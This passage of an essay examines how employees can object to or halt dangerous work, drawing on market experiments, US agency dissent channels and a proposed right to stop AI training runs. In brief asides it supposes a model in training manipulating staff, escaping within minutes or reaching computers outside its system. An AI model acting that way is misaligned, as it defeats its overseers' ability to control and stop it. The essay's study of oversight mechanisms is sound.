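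In other experiments, the excuse that someone else will do it anyway had a stronger effect. Andreas Ziegler, Giorgia Romagnoli and Theo Offerman set up markets in which traders could each buy and sell several units of a good that harmed others. If one trader declined a trade on moral grounds, a rival could easily make it instead. Moral restraint disappeared completely, mainly because traders believed others would trade anyway. These markets resemble the AI industry more than a single choice does, because labs compete repeatedly and can expand to fill a gap left by another.

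Researchers also dispute whether competition weakens moral restraint. Falk and Szech found that about 72 percent of sellers in a simple market would let a mouse die for €10 or less, compared with 46 percent of people deciding alone. Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Özdemir later showed that restraint also weakened when people made the choice repeatedly outside a market. If repetition is the cause, staff at a state laboratory that builds one dangerous system after another would become less restrained too.

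Under a national project, people could no longer use a domestic rival as an excuse, but they could still use a foreign one, as Treasury Secretary Bessent already has. None of these experiments tested whether people find a rival country a better excuse than a rival firm, though patriotism and fear of an enemy could easily make it one.

### Who takes the job, and for how much

Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber used surveys, labor-market records and a laboratory job market to study who takes work that most people consider immoral. Jobs that people rated as more immoral paid more, and in the laboratory the immorality itself raised wages. The people who took these jobs were disproportionately those who minded the immorality least.

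In a 1990s survey, the economist Robert Frank asked Cornell students whether they would rather write advertisements for the American Cancer Society or for Camel cigarettes at the same salary. Eighty-eight percent preferred the charity, and the median student wanted $15,000 more a year to work for Camel instead. The jobs were hypothetical, so the figure measures only what students said they valued.

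This suggests that, among competing firms, money can overcome many objections, and that a lab whose critics leave will replace them with people less likely to object. AI firms have plenty of money to offer, and Beri and Baker cite Sam Altman's claim that Meta offered some OpenAI staff $100 million signing bonuses. Such offers are weak evidence about researchers' morals, because labs also pay for scarce skill.

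Government pay scales would make it harder for a state project to recruit reluctant researchers with higher pay, unless it hired them through contractors. It might not need to offer more, because people who see the work as a patriotic duty wouldn't ask for extra pay. Compartmentalization could keep workers from knowing what they are building, so they couldn't demand extra pay for it, and those who would object would have no reason to stay away. If the purpose came out later, the project might have more potential objectors on its staff than a company whose aims were public from the start.

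The sorting explanation doesn't fit the frontier labs neatly either. Samuel Marks said that Anthropic's senior staff were more worried than its junior staff, the opposite of what one would expect if the people who minded least had stayed. Many of the staff think that building AI carefully is the moral choice. Schneider and colleagues studied jobs that most people agreed were bad, but AI researchers disagree about whether their own jobs are bad.

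## Formal dissent channels and how they have performed

Governments and companies can both write a right to object into their rules. Several US agencies did this decades ago, and their records help show whether a procedure can protect objectors under either kind of employer. People who use these channels usually get an answer from someone senior, but few are publicly known to have changed a policy, and many believe that objecting damaged their careers.

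The Project On Government Oversight, a nonprofit watchdog, reviewed dissent channels at six agencies in 2020. Its report, *Stifling Dissent*, distinguishes reporting channels from resolution channels. Reporting channels make leaders aware of a dissenting view but require little further action. Resolution channels require someone to investigate and reach a conclusion, so they take longer but are much more likely to lead to an identifiable change. Most resolution channels handle technical disputes.

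### Reporting a disagreement at the State Department

State Department leaders created the Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, because staff had too few ways to disagree and leaks were increasing across the government. American staff can write directly to the secretary of state's policy planners, who usually reply within 60 days but don't have to address the argument. Joseph Cassidy, a diplomat who used the channel to challenge the US embassy's political strategy in Iraq, doesn't recall getting a formal reply. He heard much later that his memo had merit, but not enough to stop a strategy already under way.

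US State Department staff have used the department's Dissent Channel only five to ten times a year, apart from a surge in the late 1970s. In 2017 more than 1,000 people signed a single message against President Trump's ban on travelers from several mostly Muslim countries. After it leaked, the White House press secretary said such staff "should either get with the program or they can go". Courts blocked the ban within days, but nothing suggests that the message influenced them.

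State Department policy forbids retaliation, but those who broke the rule have faced light penalties. In 1978 a department board found that an ambassador had retaliated against Arthur Purcell, a labor officer in Australia, for using the dissent channel. The ambassador stayed in office for three more years. In 1994 Jean Kennedy Smith, the ambassador to Ireland, retaliated against two subordinates who had used the channel to oppose a visa she supported. The secretary of state reprimanded her, but she kept her job.

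The public seldom sees dissent messages. In 1975 a House committee subpoenaed a memo in which the diplomat Thomas Boyatt had criticized American policy on Cyprus. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger persuaded the committee to accept a blend of several memos instead. The State Department released Boyatt's own text more than 30 years later, after losing a lawsuit.

### Resolving one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

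The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power, set up its Differing Professional Opinion process in 1980, a year after the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor. A directive, NRC (2023), gives the current steps:

1. An employee or contractor normally talks to managers first, then files a form that explains which settled agency position they dispute, why it matters and what they would do instead. Someone who wants confidentiality can ask a manager to act as a surrogate, who files the form and passes messages back and forth.
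2. The program manager checks within 10 business days that the dispute qualifies, and may spend another 10 trying to settle it informally.
3. If that fails, the agency appoints a panel, normally of three people with relevant expertise, including one from a list that the objector can supply. The chair is a senior official, usually from another office.
4. The panel and the objector agree on a summary of the issues. The panel then investigates and reports within 75 business days.
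5. The head of the office that produced the disputed position normally has 30 business days to decide and to explain the decision in writing. The panel's recommendations do not bind that official.
6. An employee who is still dissatisfied has 15 business days to appeal to the agency's top staff official or, for some offices, to its commissioners. They don't have to appoint a new panel. Contractors cannot appeal.

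The agency aims to decide on an objection within 135 business days, or about six months, and to settle any appeal within another 77 business days, but managers can extend these deadlines. Senior officials can act sooner if the danger looks immediate. Filing an objection does not by itself suspend the disputed position, and an objector who loses must still carry out the work that follows from the decision.

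The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* points out that an objector can nominate only one of at least three panel members, so sympathizers are never sure of a majority. A more serious weakness is that the head of the office whose position is in dispute usually makes the final decision, though an appeal moves the question to someone else.

One case shows the usual pace. On 6 October 2008, an NRC employee challenged the agency's plan for closing a long-running safety issue about debris clogging reactors' emergency cooling systems. The NRC accepted the case the same day and named a panel a month later. According to the NRC file, the panel reported in March 2009, the decision followed in late May, and the case had gone to appeal by July. That first decision took nearly eight months, and a developer could easily finish a frontier AI model's main training run in that time.

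### The Energy Department's version

The Energy Department created its dissent process in 2005 and based it partly on the NRC's. It is more relevant to weapons work than the NRC's because contractors, who run the bomb laboratories, can use it and appeal to headquarters. Decision-makers need a senior official's approval to depart from a panel's recommendations, which is a better safeguard than the NRC offers. But the decision-maker can be one of the contractor's own managers, and the panel can sometimes be a single person.

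| | State Department | NRC | Energy Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must someone resolve the dispute? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Subjects | Foreign policy | Settled technical, legal or policy positions | Technical concerns about environment, safety and health |
| Open to contractors | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who answers | Policy planning staff | Usually the head of the office concerned | A senior manager, sometimes a contractor's |
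| Can that person overrule a panel? | No panel | Yes | Only with senior approval |
| Appeal | None | Employees only | Yes, including contractors |

The Energy Department's process covers a narrow range of subjects. A Livermore engineer could use it to report unsafe handling of plutonium, but probably not to argue that the laboratory should stop designing a warhead. Enforcement has also been weak. Federal auditors found that the department had punished contractors for retaliating against whistleblowers only three times in 20 years, once with just a stern letter, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear weapons contractors repeatedly stifle whistleblowers, auditors say*.

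### Use, success and retaliation

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission filed a little over three Differing Professional Opinions a year between 2010 and 2018. Almost 15 times a year, they used a simpler process for objecting to draft documents before the agency settles its position. The agency then had between 3,000 and 4,000 employees, so about one in a thousand filed a Differing Professional Opinion each year. The low rate could mean that informal discussion works well or that people are afraid to file.

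POGO gives no success rate for any agency, but it says changed or clarified policies are not uncommon results at the NRC. In 2019, for example, an employee who had lost a dispute over reactor fuel appealed, and the agency then made several changes to its procedures. Its top staff official thanked the employee for helping to protect public health and safety.

The agency's own review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), collected more than 400 concerns about the two processes. Tracking data confirmed complaints that the processes were slow but could not be used to test the other concerns. The people Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the agency would keep both processes even if they never changed a decision, because staff should be able to get a formal answer. Providing a formal answer is a reasonable aim for an employer, but it would not satisfy a researcher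 who believes a training run could kill people.

In a 2016 survey, every respondent who had filed a Differing Professional Opinion reported negative consequences, such as exclusion from meetings. In a 2013 survey, 75 percent of respondents who had objected to drafts said their performance ratings had suffered. Few people answered either survey, and the results depend on their own judgments of their managers' motives. But concern about retaliation predates both surveys. NRC (2002), a review panel's report, advised the agency to add an appeal and "take steps to minimize fear of retaliation". Troy Pruett, a senior manager who filed an objection himself, wrote in 2017 that executives had called such filings "nuclear bombs".

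Inspectors general, who are supposed to investigate retaliation, can recommend remedies but not order them. They can also act against dissenters. In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general referred Lawrence Criscione, an engineer at the agency, to the Justice Department for possible prosecution for computer fraud. Criscione had sent congressional offices an unclassified report about the danger to a reactor if a dam upstream failed. Prosecutors declined the case, and Criscione kept his job.

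Whistleblower law might not protect federal employees who use only official dissent channels. It protects employees who exercise "any appeal, complaint, or grievance right" that a law, rule or regulation grants. The Office of Special Counsel, which handles their retaliation claims, told the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) that it is "untested" whether this covers dissent channels. POGO wants Congress to cover them explicitly.

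### A right to halt an AI training run

NASA managers usually put a decision on hold while someone contests it, and can go ahead only if they acknowledge and accept the risk. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, by Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, proposes rules that go further than NASA's for an AI project under direct US government control.

Her design has a slow channel and a fast one. The slow channel resembles the NRC's. A panel, perhaps from the project's internal audit team, would rule on technical objections. Objectors could stay anonymous by using a surrogate, and they could appeal the panel's ruling. Contractors could use this channel too.

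The fast channel would let any member of the technical staff stop a training run. A duty officer would have to carry out the request without asking anyone else. Senior staff would take turns in this role and stay away from the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Extending the halt would require approval from increasingly senior people, up to a board of technical experts with the final say on whether training resumed. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to make the board's decisions binding.

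Longer halts should need more approval because they waste more money. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose a training run costs $500 million over 100 days and the feared accident would cause $1 billion in damage. Stopping the run for an hour wastes about $208,000 of computing time, which is worthwhile if the halt has at least a 1 in 5,000 chance of preventing the accident. A day's halt costs $5 million and needs a 1 in 200 chance, while a two-week halt costs $70 million and needs a 7 percent chance. A junior engineer's suspicion may justify an hour's halt, but a two-week halt needs evidence that other people have examined. An accident that killed many people would justify much longer halts on much weaker evidence.

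Hastings-Woodhouse recognizes that someone might use the halt to sabotage the project while claiming to worry about safety. Staff could instead request a halt, and the compliance or risk team would quickly review the request. That would be too slow if a model could escape within minutes, so she considers an immediate halt the most cautious policy. She relies on the requirement for senior approval after an hour to limit abuse.

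It would be hard to tell a saboteur from a sincere objector. Someone who believes the whole project is reckless could honestly see a reason to stop it every night. If 1,000 employees each used the power to halt a run once a year for an hour, the project would lose about 42 days. Managers would therefore want to punish frequent users, and in a classified project they could suspend a person's security clearance, which courts are unlikely to review. Hastings-Woodhouse would strengthen whistleblower law to protect people who have a "reasonable belief" that speaking up makes a catastrophe less likely. That would help people who report a danger, but the project would also need a rule protecting those who halt a run in good faith and turn out to be wrong.

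### Stop-work authority in industry

Hastings-Woodhouse borrows the idea from factories and construction sites. Toyota lets anyone on its production line pull a cord when they suspect a problem with quality or safety. Pulling the cord usually brings a team leader first, and the line stops if the leader can't fix the problem before the car reaches a set point. Workers can pull it often because each pull causes little disruption and managers expect it.

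Many companies in hazardous industries also have stop-work programs, which let workers interrupt a job they consider dangerous. American law guarantees only a narrower right to refuse a dangerous task oneself. In 1974 two workers at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio refused to step onto a wire screen high above the floor, through which a colleague had recently fallen to his death. The company sent them home without pay and reprimanded them. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that protects workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury and have no time to get official help, though it does not let them close the factory.

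The Energy Department's safety rules let contractor staff at its sites stop work when they find an imminent danger to workers. Stop-work authority has lasted in industry partly because it concerns how people do a job, and coworkers can see a hazard such as a leak or a faulty screen. But a researcher who fears what a model will do after release is objecting to the product, and colleagues may see no danger.

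### What companies offer

Formal dissent channels at AI companies are mostly for reporting concerns. OpenAI's published policy lets staff raise concerns through an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation. In its 2024 safety policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy, with a route to the board if the complaint concerned the official in charge of it. California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to send monthly updates to people who use their anonymous channels, and to share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. Neither the company policies nor the law requires an independent panel to decide whether the employee is right.

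In September 2024, Sam Altman left OpenAI's safety committee, and its remaining directors gained the power to delay a model's release. Employees can bring evidence to such a committee but cannot make it act.

Alex Turner tried to design a stronger review process for Google's government contracts. *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* proposes a seven-person review body, with four people from AI research, two from the division that sells to governments and one independent expert. It would check contracts against two standards, one on human control over the use of force and one on mass profiling. Contracts that might breach either standard would wait up to ten business days for review, with one possible ten-day extension.

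The body could not block a contract, but a yearly report to AI staff would state how many times the chief executive had overruled it. Google could dissolve the body only after giving those staff 30 days' notice and disclosing any unresolved findings. Turner wanted to prevent the company from abandoning the system as quietly as it had dropped its weapons pledge.

These terms show how much Turner expected to have to concede. Lawyers would keep the body's deliberations confidential, so staff might learn that leaders had overruled it three times but not which contracts were involved. Even so, the number of overrulings would have given future petitions better evidence than rumors and leaks. Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Google did not evaluate the proposal.

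A conscience clause gives an individual the right to decline particular work on moral grounds. Medicine has the best-known examples. Under a US law from the 1970s, nobody has to assist in research funded by the federal health department if doing so would violate their religious beliefs or moral convictions. Congress could attach a similar condition to public money for AI that goes to companies or national laboratories.

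AI companies have offered less. In 2018 Microsoft defended its military work but told employees that it would support those who wanted to move to another project. This promise did not give them a contractual right to move. DeepMind's new union in Britain could ask for a contract clause granting that right, but the law would not oblige Google to negotiate over it.

Even a strong clause mainly protects the objector's conscience, because the employer can usually give the task to someone else. Such a clause would also be hard to apply to work on a general-purpose model.

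### Safety teams under the White House accord

The accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 calls for four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the team and the auditor would report to the committee, which would make sure the company fixed the problems they found. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements.

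The companies have since agreed to form the teams and hire auditors by 31 December. They are also due to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim for the board committee to meet by then. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

None of the four layers gives ordinary employees a right to complain, stay anonymous or halt anything. They could still help an engineer whose manager dismisses a warning. The engineer could take it to the internal team, which can reach the board without going through the manager. Whether this works will depend on who can fire the team's members and whether the auditor talks to staff without their managers present.

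### A training run stops at midnight

If an engineer sees signs that a model in training is trying to reach computers outside its own system, stopping the run is technically routine. Meta's researchers reported in 2022 that hardware failures had caused at least 35 manual restarts during two months of training a large language model. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, so stopping loses only the work since the last copy.

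| | State project under Hastings-Woodhouse's design | Private lab with the accord's teams in place |
|---|---|---|
| Midnight | The duty officer must stop the run | The engineer stops it, if their access allows |
| Who can restart it that night | Senior staff, if they settle the concern | The manager of the run |
| By 1 a.m. | The compliance and risk teams have a written report | The manager knows, and perhaps the safety team |
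| By morning | If the threat is credible, the board and a senior government official know | Research leaders know, and can overrule the manager |
| Who decides on a long halt | The board, after seeing evidence that resuming is safe | The chief executive, unless the board steps in |
| Outsiders | Only people with clearance | Nobody, unless the law requires a report |

In the state version, the engineer can stop the run without first convincing a manager, and their report must reach people outside the team within an hour. The weakness is that extending the halt requires senior approval, so it might lapse if nobody senior answers the phone at 1 a.m. A safer rule would keep the run stopped until a named person accepted responsibility for restarting it, much as NASA managers must accept the risk when they override a dissent.

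In the company version, the engineer would rely on ordinary technical access to stop the run, because no frontier lab is publicly known to give every engineer the authority to stop one over safety. The manager could restart the run within minutes, perhaps after deciding that the signs came from a software fault. If the engineer stopped it again, the company could treat that as insubordination. SB 53 might protect the engineer's warning, but it does not clearly protect halting the run.

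A company could immediately adopt every part of the state version. It would need a duty officer, a one-hour reporting rule and a board willing to decide. If the board ignored its engineers, they could still resign and join a competitor. But executives could cancel the rules when a rival pulled ahead, as Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt. A government project could write the board's authority into law, which would make it harder for officials to discard, although they could still choose the board's members.

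The public would probably not hear about the halt in either version. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but a suspicion that turned out to be a software fault would not qualify. An engineer who revealed the details would risk a lawsuit in the company version, and prison in the state version if officials had classified the details.
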